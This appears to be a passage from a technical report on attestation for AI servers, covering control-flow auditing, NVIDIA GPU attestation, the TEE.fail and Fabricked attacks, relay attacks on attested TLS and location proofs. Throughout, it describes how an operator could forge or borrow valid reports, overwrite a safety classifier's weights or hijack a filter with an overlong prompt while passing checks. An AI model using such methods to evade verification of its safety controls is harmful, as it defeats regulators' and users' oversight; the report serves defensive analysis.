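Neither system holds back the program's actions before a report. The TRACES prototype sends a report at least every five seconds, and until the next report a hijacked program can run a motor or dispense a drug. Auditing ensures that the verifier learns how the attack happened, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

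This waiting wastes much of the device's time. In March 2026, *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* introduced CARAMEL, which extends ACFA so that the program can keep running while the log is being sent. It splits the log's memory in half and gives the trusted hardware its own communication link. When the first half is full, the hardware sends it while the program fills the second. The device pauses only if the second half fills before the verifier has replied.

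The paper compares both systems with attestation that doesn't guarantee delivery, using four programs and a network delay of 100 milliseconds per round trip.

| System | Memory for the log | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 48.9% to 70.9% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 24.8% to 41.3% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 15.5% to 22.6% |

With 4 KB, the application's share of processor time was between 35.6% and 150% higher than with ACFA. On a complete chip, CARAMEL needs 2.2% more logic and 4.3% more registers than ACFA.

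The evidence still arrives, as the paper says, but this gain can reduce security by giving an attacker more time to act. If an attacker hijacks the program just before the first half of the log fills up, ACFA would pause the program at that point, while CARAMEL lets it continue. Sending 1 KB takes about 0.09 seconds at the prototype's link speed, so with the network delay the attacker gets roughly another 0.2 seconds, unless the second half fills first. That extra time could matter if the device controls a motor, though it hardly matters for a temperature sensor.

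### When to stop

Under ACFA's strict policy, pausing also lets anyone who can jam the network stop the program for as long as they like. A jammer could, for example, stop an uncompromised syringe pump halfway through a dose. Caulfield and colleagues defend the policy by saying that "it remains unclear why one would aim to guarantee availability to a compromised application", but while the device is waiting, nobody knows whether the application is compromised.

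ACFA can also resume the program after a time limit. TRACES describes a similar option, in which the program runs until the next timer expires and the device then sends the old and new logs together. Caulfield and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an attacker up to one more timer period. Stopping is probably acceptable for a sensor in a nuclear plant, which is ACFA's example of a case for the strict policy, but probably not for a pump that is keeping someone alive.

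HPCCFA avoids the jamming problem because the tracer is on the same machine. The host can refuse to run the tracer, but it could just as easily switch the machine off, so withholding output until the path is checked gives it no new power. But an outsider can use the check to deny service to others. One overlong prompt that hijacks the filter makes the monitor stop the whole enclave, cutting off its other users, and the attacker can send the same prompt again after a restart.

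For a safety filter, an outage is still better than releasing a dangerous answer. The operator can run several copies of the server so that one bad prompt doesn't stop them all, but must still find and fix the bug to end the attacks. Saving the prompts that led to rejected runs would help, since the counts alone aren't enough to find the bug.

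## NVIDIA GPU attestation: what the accelerator's root of trust vouches for

HPCCFA's counters cover only the CPU, but a chatbot's model usually runs on a GPU, and a safety filter's classifier often does too. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 has a confidential mode in which the GPU can produce its own signed attestation report. This mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

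NVIDIA has published overviews of the design, but most of the firmware is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs much of the undocumented design. The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log what passes between a virtual machine and an H100, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't observe what happens inside the GPU, so their account of that part is inference.

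### How the GPU starts

According to NVIDIA, the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software or firmware can read it. Three small processors on the GPU share the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts incoming commands and data.

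The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the startup sequence for Hopper GPUs and the newer Blackwell generation:

1. The FSP boots from read-only code inside the GPU as soon as the power comes on.
2. The driver sends the FSP the location of a small loader program for the GSP, along with the loader's hash and signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader.
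4. The loader checks the GSP's main firmware and starts it.

The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, but the driver can't alter it without invalidating NVIDIA's signature. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

Public sources conflict on which processor signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues note that an NVIDIA talk credited the FSP with attestation while the patents credit SEC2, and they think SEC2 is more likely. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an NVIDIA engineer says that part of the GSP's firmware signs the report. Gu and colleagues argue that whether the FSP or SEC2 signs it doesn't affect security, because a verifier has to trust both.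 That's true, but the conflicting accounts also show how little of the root of trust an outsider can check.

### The attestation key and its certificates

The rest of the process is better established, because Gu and colleagues could extract the reports and certificates. The GPU doesn't sign reports with the fused device key itself. It derives a separate attestation key by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware:

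$$\text{attestation key} = f(\text{fused secret},\ \text{firmware measurements})$$

The key changes if the measured firmware changes, so an old version with a known flaw can't sign reports under the corrected version's key.

A verifier uses five certificates to trace the attestation key back to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking reports and is signed with the fused device key. The device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU. The other three belong to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identities, the GPU model, and NVIDIA's root authority. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the rest. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead. It also checks an NVIDIA service for revoked certificates.

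The verifier then sends a nonce and receives the report, which contains 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (firmware stored on the graphics card). The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions, called reference integrity manifests, and compares them with the records.

If everything matches, the guest can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, which lets the GPU run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform. NVIDIA warns that if the guest later switches the state back, the driver fails to load and the virtual machine needs a reset.

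The ready state stops an honest guest from using the GPU too early. It is less useful to a remote client, because software in the guest sets it and the GPU's report doesn't record it, as the security firm CENSUS found when it tested H100s on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) calls the state a practical safeguard. A client who wants to know whether the guest checked the GPU has to request the GPU's evidence too, or rely on the guest's measured software to have done the check.

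### The protected region and the encrypted channel

Most of the GPU's memory is in a protected region that the host can't read or write. The GPU can't read the guest's private memory, so the GPU and the guest exchange data through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory that the host can also access.

To make this safe, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret when the driver starts. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden even if the host reads their messages, and derive all their other keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on the H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. CENSUS also found 44 in use.

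To load the classifier's weights, the guest encrypts them and writes the result to a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data, checks its authentication tag for tampering, and decrypts it into the protected region. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so the host can't replay an old message.

Gu and colleagues tested how well confidential mode blocks the host's access by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those fields do and why the host needs them.

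Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the encryption. The white paper says every request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. On the paths they could inspect, encryption or signatures protected the main contents, but some accompanying control information was readable, and the timing of large transfers could reveal their size. The host could also alter some control fields, which might let it reorder, repeat or skip certain operations, or forge a signal that one had finished. They call this a partial loss of integrity and reported it to NVIDIA. They don't report recovering any weights or prompts.

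They couldn't assess the most important path, which carries CUDA programs and their data, because the software that handles it is closed. They call their description of how that path should work "reasoned speculation".

### What the report covers

According to NVIDIA, GPU attestation measures the hardware configuration, the firmware and VBIOS, the hardware's state during boot, "Runtime / Dynamic States", the microcode the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed proprietary data. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier receives, including the GPU's model and identity, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled, and whether the nonce and measurements match.

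The hardware measurements are detailed enough to cause false alarms. NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disabled faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs. The repaired GPUs then failed attestation with older drivers because, according to NVIDIA, those drivers didn't recognize the new configuration as legitimate.

Despite its name, the "Runtime / Dynamic States" entry is very unlikely to cover the customer's own software running on the GPU. NVIDIA describes it as the states and configurations of the GPU during operation, without further detail. NVIDIA generates the expected values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, so it can't have a hash for a classifier that a customer trains six months later.

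| Item | Does the GPU's report cover it? | Other possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the GPU | Yes | None needed |
| Firmware on the GPU | Yes | None needed |
| Hardware configuration, secure boot, debug status | Yes | None needed |
| NVIDIA driver in the guest | Version only | The guest's own measurements |
| GPU kernels that programs launch | No | Load-time hashes of the files, or runtime checks such as WarpGuard |
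| Model weights | No | Load-time hashes of the files |
| Path through the program or its GPU kernels | No | Control-flow attestation |
| Later changes to weights or code in GPU memory | No | Hashing the memory again |

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly". CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange.

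So a valid report means, as NVIDIA puts it, that the hardware is "genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware". If an attacker inside the guest overwrites the classifier's weights in GPU memory so that dangerous prompts score 0.1, the next report will still be valid.

NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could leak information about the workload, so adding a check like HPCCFA's would be difficult. A development mode leaves the counters on, but a careful verifier rejects a GPU in that mode, as CENSUS's test server did.

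### What repeating the handshake would add

In its July 2026 description of confidential computing, NVIDIA calls the attestation handshake "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage because attestation then adds no delay to individual requests. A client could still ask for a new report every minute.

A new report with a fresh nonce would show that a GPU with the same identity is still responding and that its firmware and configuration still match. The verifier would also detect whether NVIDIA had revoked a certificate since the last check, for instance after discovering a flaw. If the measured "dynamic states" include settings that can change during operation, a second report might also reveal changes to them.

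Repeating attestation adds little for the firmware, though. The hardware already blocks changes until the next reset, and a reset destroys the session keys, which would noticeably disrupt a running model server. Repeating it adds nothing for the GPU kernels and weights, because neither is in the report, and AMD's launch digest has the same limit.

A deployer who wants fresh evidence about the weights would have to produce it separately. For example, a measured program in the guest could periodically hash the weights in GPU memory and put the result in the CPU's attestation report. The verifier would then rely on that program, the driver and the GPU kernel that computes the hash.

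### Why a compromised virtual machine defeats the GPU's protections

The GPU receives all its data and code from the guest. The guest's driver negotiates the encryption keys, and its software decides which GPU kernels to launch and which weights to copy. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the integrity of the GPU's protections.

If an outsider exploits a memory bug in the model server, like the ones in Triton, and takes over the guest, they can use the real driver with the real keys. To replace the classifier's weights, they copy new ones to the GPU in the usual way. The copy engine accepts the data because the authentication tag is correct. The encryption also protects the attacker's commands from interference by the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, from March 2026, acknowledges that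 confidential execution doesn't prevent application vulnerabilities.

An attacker who controls the host could also reach the GPU's data through a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protections. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of such flaws. This is why *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing clusters, describes the CPU as "the attestation trust anchor" even when a GPU does most of the computation.

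A verifier therefore has to start with the CPU's report. On Intel TDX, the runtime registers can cover the kernel and the root hash of a dm-verity disk. If that disk holds the driver, the model server and the weights, the verifier knows which weights the server was meant to load. From the GPU's report, the verifier also learns that the server sent them to a genuine GPU with the expected firmware. Neither report covers what happens to the weights after that.

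The CPU and GPU reports also need to belong together. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier sends one nonce, and the guest collects CPU evidence, GPU evidence and its own measurements for that nonce. A key server releases the key to the encrypted model only after checking this evidence. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., May 2026) proposes a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

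Intel's combined check didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it in April 2025. The testers instead linked the TDX and GPU reports by hand, putting the hash of their server's certificate in the TDX report and then requesting the GPU's report over a connection that used the same certificate. A matching nonce proves that both reports are recent, but not that the GPU is in the same machine, so it doesn't rule out borrowed GPU reports like those in TEE.fail and Fabricked.

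### What Blackwell changes

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper can assign eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but in this mode it encrypts only the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to performance considerations. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections could read or alter the data. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

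Blackwell is also designed to replace the bounce buffers. With a suitable CPU, the GPU could access the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted link, without the extra copying. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on both generations. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, confidential computing extends to the next generation, Rubin, including a system that fills a rack.

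These changes protect more of the data in transit. They don't add GPU kernels or weights to the attestation report.

NVIDIA measured the slowdown from confidential mode on eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra hardware, using a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The largest loss came with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss never exceeded 3.6%.

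Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a separate set of tests on B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, so like NVIDIA they have an interest in low figures. But they also published the bad ones:

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, with graphs and software patches | Under 1% |
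| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Model servers with unsuitable default settings | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Most of the avoidable loss comes from launching GPU kernels one at a time. Each launch normally takes 3.45 microseconds of CPU time, but confidential mode raises this to 15.7 because the command goes through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step of text generation, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. CUDA graphs, which let the program record all the launches once and submit them together, reduced this ratio to 1.04.

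Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink, and encrypting that traffic takes time however the program submits its work. Both studies measure only the overhead of encryption and isolation. Repeatedly measuring the weights or tracing GPU kernels would add to it.

### Should the firmware be closed?

The best argument for firmware that only NVIDIA can write and sign is that nobody else, including a chatbot operator or cloud provider, can install a modified version that forges measurements. When somebody finds a flaw, NVIDIA can issue a fix and revoke the old version. Over several generations, NVIDIA has added protections including encrypted firmware, revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs the chip to make it skip a check.

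Even if customers can read the firmware, they still have to trust NVIDIA because it designed the chip. A hidden flaw in the silicon could defeat sound open-source firmware. In *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its GPUs contain backdoors and argues that building them in would help hackers.

Most of this supports NVIDIA's control over signing, not secrecy. NVIDIA could publish the source code and still be the only company able to sign a working version. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to look for bugs and protects trade secrets, but it also hinders honest researchers. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine how CUDA traffic is protected, which a customer might want to know before sending medical records to the GPU.

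Closed firmware also makes the measurements less informative. With open-source software and a reproducible build, a verifier can read the code, compile it and compute the expected hash. With the GPU, the verifier compares the hash of NVIDIA's firmware with a value that NVIDIA supplies, so a match shows only that the firmware is a version NVIDIA approved. If the company made a mistake, or a government forced it to sign a malicious version, the manifest would contain the matching hash and attestation would succeed. CENSUS lists firmware that outsiders cannot verify as one of the main limitations it found.

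How much the closed firmware matters depends on whom the verifier suspects. A regulator checking whether a chatbot company is running its safety filter mainly needs to guard against cheating by that company, and NVIDIA has little reason to help the company cheat. For that regulator, the missing measurements of weights and GPU kernels are a much bigger problem than the closed firmware. A government that suspects NVIDIA, or the country it operates from, can't resolve that suspicion with a report from NVIDIA's own firmware.

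## TEE.fail and Fabricked: valid reports from machines that were not protected

All the checks described so far end in a signature, which a verifier accepts because only protected hardware should be able to produce it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers obtained valid reports that misled the verifier. They stole a signing key from Intel hardware, made an AMD processor sign a false measurement, and showed how an attacker could present one machine's report as another's.

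### TEE.fail: a stolen Intel key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the memory of current server processors. With physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted an attestation key from fully patched Intel machines. The key let them sign TDX reports containing any measurements they chose, on any computer, without a TEE.

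The forged reports received "UpToDate", Intel's highest grade for whether a platform's security fixes are current. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, one of them had nonsensical measurements and still verified at that level.

A chatbot operator with such a key can run a server with no safety filter and sign a report that contains the correct hashes for the filtered version, including the runtime registers and the root hash of the disk. The report can also contain the client's nonce and the hash of the unprotected server's public key. Every check then passes, however often the client repeats it. The operator can also forge runtime evidence if the client relies on the same signature to authenticate it. If HPCCFA ran on TDX, for example, the forged report could identify the correct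 tracer when no tracer was running.

The attack works because of how these processors encrypt memory. Memory chips are separate from the processor, so a TEE has to encrypt data before storing it there. Current server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the result depends only on the key, the address and the value:

$$\text{ciphertext} = E_K(\text{address},\ \text{value})$$

Storing the same value at the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the safety filter always writes its decision, refuse or answer, to one address. Somebody watching the encrypted memory can see which of two ciphertexts each request produces, and can learn what both mean from a single prompt that the filter is sure to refuse. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of leak to recover Intel's key.

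Encrypting with a counter that changes on every write would hide the repetition, but the processor would have to store and protect all the counters. Intel's earlier design for PCs also detected altered memory and the replacement of new data with old. Chuang and colleagues say Intel gave up these protections on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. An AI server could hardly have used the older design, since even a small language model needs several gigabytes.

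Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so these processors will always be vulnerable.

On an AMD Zen 5 server, the team recovered a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD had added a feature to Zen 5 that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone with access to the memory hardware.

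### Borrowing somebody else's GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as if it came from their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation without needing to steal a key from NVIDIA, even though the two applications they were running, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model, had no TEE protection.

A GPU's report doesn't identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU. Normally, measured software in the guest links the two by requesting the attached GPU's report and passing it on. With a forged CPU report, the guest could be running any software, which could pass on a report from any GPU. The verifier receives two valid reports with the right nonce, while the model runs on an ordinary GPU that the operator can inspect and alter.

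One genuine confidential GPU could supply reports for many unprotected servers. A verifier that recorded GPU identities might notice the duplicates, but only if it received reports from many of those servers.

Public documents from mid-2026 show that this has only partly changed. In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid described verification on Blackwell as checking a TDX report together with a separate NVIDIA report. Intel's combined service also collects the two reports separately, checks the CPU's itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA.

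*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) goes further by putting the NVIDIA report in the TDX report's user data field. In practice this means a hash of the report, because the field holds only 64 bytes. Nobody can then pair the TDX report with a different GPU report. This is a sensible precaution against mixing up genuine reports, but someone who can forge the TDX report can also put the hash of a borrowed GPU report in it.

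*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed format for Microsoft's Azure cloud, updated in July. An optional field records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown, but its definition doesn't specify how a verifier should establish this. The format also assumes that the GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out many large models.

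In a stronger design, the GPU would sign a value that identifies its encrypted session with the guest, so a report borrowed from another machine would identify the wrong session. But an operator could still connect the GPU to an unprotected guest and forge the CPU report for that guest. To prevent this, the GPU would have to check whether the guest was protected, and the evidence for that comes from the CPU.

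### Fabricked: false measurements under a genuine signature

TEE.fail requires someone to open the server. In April 2026, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) disclosed a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that can be exploited with software alone. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware. A cloud provider controls both, and AMD's design is supposed to work without trusting either.

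The flaw let researchers from ETH Zurich interfere with how the Secure Processor sets up memory protection. The processor reported success even though the protection wasn't effective. The host could then read and write the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

In one test, the team started an altered guest image and obtained a report with the measurement of the original. The attack worked every time. The signature was genuine, so checking certificates or looking for a stolen key would not have revealed the change.

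In another test, they turned on a debugging mode after a guest had passed attestation. This mode lets the host read and write the guest's memory, and turning it on took 1.6 milliseconds on average. The guest couldn't detect the change. A later report should include the debugging setting, but a host that can replace the measurement might be able to hide the setting as well.

Checks inside the guest would not be reliable either. PS-UIE, for example, protects its monitor from the guest's Linux kernel, but a host with this access could rewrite the monitor or patch line 2 of the safety filter directly.

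The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) refers in its summary to "some Zen 5-based products", yet its list of affected products goes back to Zen 3:

| Server processors | Generation | AMD's release date for the fix | Minimum SNP version in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
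| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

Fixes for most of the embedded versions followed in January and February 2026, and AMD was aiming for April for the embedded 9005 series.

The last column matters most to a remote verifier, because a dishonest host has no reason to install the fix. The verifier should reject any report with a version number lower than the one listed there. The published attack replaced the guest's measurement but not the firmware version, so this check should expose an unpatched machine. A verifier that checks only the signature and the launch digest would still accept that machine's report.

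Customers heard about the flaw months after the fixes were ready. Schlüter and colleagues reported it to AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its notice on 14 April 2026. The researchers point out that in this field, cloud providers have to install patches before customers hear about a flaw, even though the providers may be the attackers.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also broke SEV-SNP through the Secure Processor, in the same year as *Fabricked*. Too little of Intel's design is public for *Fabricked* to test whether Intel has a similar problem. The paper cites a Google review that found no weakness of this kind in TDX, though the reviewers complained about the lack of documentation.

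### Relay attacks: a true report about another machine

A report can also be genuine and correct but come from the wrong machine. Putting the hash of the guest's public key in the report prevents this only while the matching private key stays inside the guest.

Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, depended on that assumption. It uses attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures web connections. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a relay attack on versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel. An attacker who obtains the temporary private key for a connection can divert the client to another machine and still present the genuine guest's report, so the client cannot detect the diversion from the report.

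In the chatbot example, an operator could keep one attested server with a working filter and use its reports to vouch for a second server that has no filter. The measurements would be correct, but they would describe a server the user isn't talking to.

Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet discovered the flaw with ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. In a post to the TLS standards group, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, they recommend tying the report to the connection with an exporter, a value that both ends calculate from secrets they share:

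$$x = \text{Export}(\text{shared secret of this connection})$$

Suppose the client is connected to the attacker, who has a separate connection to the genuine guest. The two connections have different secrets, so they produce different values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The genuine guest puts $x_2$ in its report, but the client expects $x_1$ and rejects the report. Stealing the guest's private key doesn't make the two values match.

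In slides from a July standards meeting, Sardar (2026) lists three other draft protocols as vulnerable to the same problem. One has been revised, but the IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an August draft from the discoverers, explains that the revision's new link between report and connection still contains no shared secret. Attesting again after the connection is set up might prevent the relay, but if it does, the discoverers see little reason to attest during the setup as well. Sardar also mentions five more vulnerabilities awaiting disclosure, three of them with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the published one.

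Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, says that the hardware's root of trust is intact and that the flaw is in how software links a report to a connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, but the distinction is right. Software updates can therefore fix the flaw, and a client has to check the connection protocol as carefully as the measurements.

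The operator can exploit a weak protocol more easily than an outsider, who has to steal the private key. The operator chooses the guest's software and could have it receive a key from outside. Sardar notes that a key offers no protection if anyone besides the attested program can access it. A verifier therefore needs to confirm that the measured code generates its own key and never exports it.

### "Out of scope"

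Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

This is a reasonable position for a bank that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud provider. According to the essay by Ritual's employee, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger couldn't easily get in, and an insider would risk leaving evidence or being reported by a colleague.

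*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a presentation from AMD, lists installing malicious devices among the things an untrusted provider might do. So SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a provider who plugs a hostile card into the server but, oddly, not one who taps its memory.

AMD has also fixed a physical attack that it considered out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the flaw, which is in the Secure Processor, and offers updates as an extra layer of defence. That flaw could be fixed in firmware, whereas the weakness behind TEE.fail is in the memory encryption itself. AMD's different response to TEE.fail therefore probably depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, as well as on the threat model.

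Attestation evidence is much less useful when the operator is the suspect and the threat model excludes physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the party who runs the chip from the chip's manufacturer and from the party who controls the data. A chatbot company that runs its own servers runs the chip, chooses the software, and employs the guards who control physical access to the machines.

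The company also needs to extract a key only once. It could do this on one server, perhaps in a laboratory, and use the key to sign reports for the rest. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual employee's essay. A large company might decide that cheating isn't worth the risk of a whistleblower, but that depends on the company's incentives, and a TDX report provides no evidence about those. A regulator shouldn't treat a TDX report from an operator's own hardware as strong evidence that the operator isn't cheating.

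Rezabek (2026) argues that the move to confidential virtual machines has effectively made TEEs a cloud-only technology, which excludes attackers with physical access. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show that the machine is in a cloud, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that it could be in somebody's basement.

### Proving where the server is

Since TEE.fail, several projects have tried to add evidence about a server's location or owner. The simplest approach is a list of approved processors. Intel's certificate for a TDX report contains an identifier for the physical processor, which a forger can't change without invalidating Intel's signature. If an attacker signs a report with a key stolen from a server that isn't on the list, the verifier can therefore recognize the processor as unapproved and reject the report.

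Google now publishes a registry of these identifiers for its own TDX hosts. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the lookup to its verification library, and it takes one web request. A companion check in Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* covers the individual virtual machine as well as the host. An attacker would need a key from a processor inside one of Google's data centres to get a forged report past the registry check. The registry is probably the most useful remedy available now, but it covers only TDX on Google Cloud.

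Rezabek and colleagues propose a method that also checks the software underneath the guest. The verifier receives the TDX report and a second report from a TPM certified by the cloud provider. Both record parts of the same boot, so the verifier can check that they match. The team built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers and proved in a formal model that the method prevents an attacker from combining reports from different machines. The method needs runtime registers, so it doesn't work on AMD. The team also assumes that the data centre's owner is honest about physical security, on the grounds that the damage to the provider's reputation would outweigh any gain from cheating.

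Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. In their essay, the Ritual employee calls this the most important near-term development, but says that Intel hadn't yet released the tools and that nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance of mostly blockchain companies, uses outside witnesses for cases where the hosting company won't sign anything. Its plan has three levels:

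- At level 1, people verify in person that a provider controls a specific machine.
- Level 2 adds the cryptographic method from Rezabek and colleagues.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

zkVerify (2025) reported the first verification ceremony that December. The cloud company Phala, whose software was among the targets of TEE.fail, says that the scheme lets anyone confirm where its servers are and detect relocated hardware. The essay is less enthusiastic. It says that only level 1 was operating, that the public registry had no way to search it, and that checking every processor in person won't scale.

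Network delays offer evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that takes $\rho$ seconds must come from within

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \rho \times 200{,}000\ \text{km}$$

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) combined measurements from 168 places to locate a rented B200 GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The method rejected all 11 false locations they tried. It uses reply times to limit how far away the machine can be. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds, for example, puts it within 79 km of the place that sent the request. The host can seem farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer than it is because the reply can't travel faster than light.

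An operator could still cheat by putting a relay near the claimed location. To prevent this, Alpay and Alpay also measure tiny timing differences inside the GPU as a fingerprint, which the verifier must have recorded from the right GPU beforehand. Their test distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. Because these are different products, the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two B200s, and they cite earlier work for that. A circle with a 44 km radius covers about 6,000 square kilometres, which is often small enough to confirm the server's country or region, but not that it is in a particular locked room.

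Location evidence helps against a dishonest operator only if someone else controls the building. For example, if a small chatbot company rents TDX machines from Google, Google's registry is useful evidence because the company has no physical access to the hardware. But if Google runs its own chatbot on its own servers, the registry only confirms that Google, the operator in question, owns them. An ownership endorsement has the same limit.

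If a company owns its data centres, a regulator would need independent people to inspect the hardware, as in Proof of Cloud's level 1. An inspector can confirm that nothing is attached to the memory on the day of the visit. The operator could later extract a key and remove the equipment before the next visit, much as malware erases itself between two measurements. Tamper-evident seals or continuous monitoring could cover the time between visits, but Proof of Cloud's monitoring level was only a specification when the essay appeared.

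## WarpGuard: following execution across the CPU and the GPU

NVIDIA's attestation report doesn't cover the GPU kernels that a program launches, so it can't reveal that an attacker has hijacked one. Early studies of GPU security concluded that hijacking a kernel would be difficult, because the GPU kept return addresses in an undisclosed place and stored code separately from data.

*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) found that neither point holds for NVIDIA's newer GPUs, which have had a different instruction format since 2017. Programmers write GPU kernels in CUDA, an extension of C and C++, so they can have buffer overflows too. An overflow can overwrite a return address in GPU memory, much as the overlong prompt does in `score_prompt`, and the GPU then runs whatever code the attacker points it to.

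GPUs also lack the CPU rule that memory can't be both writable and executable. Guo and colleagues found that data pages on NVIDIA GPUs are executable and code pages are writable, so an attacker can inject new code as well as reuse existing code. The team used these weaknesses to change a neural network's weights, which in the worst case made it no better than random guessing. They told NVIDIA about the weaknesses in October 2023.

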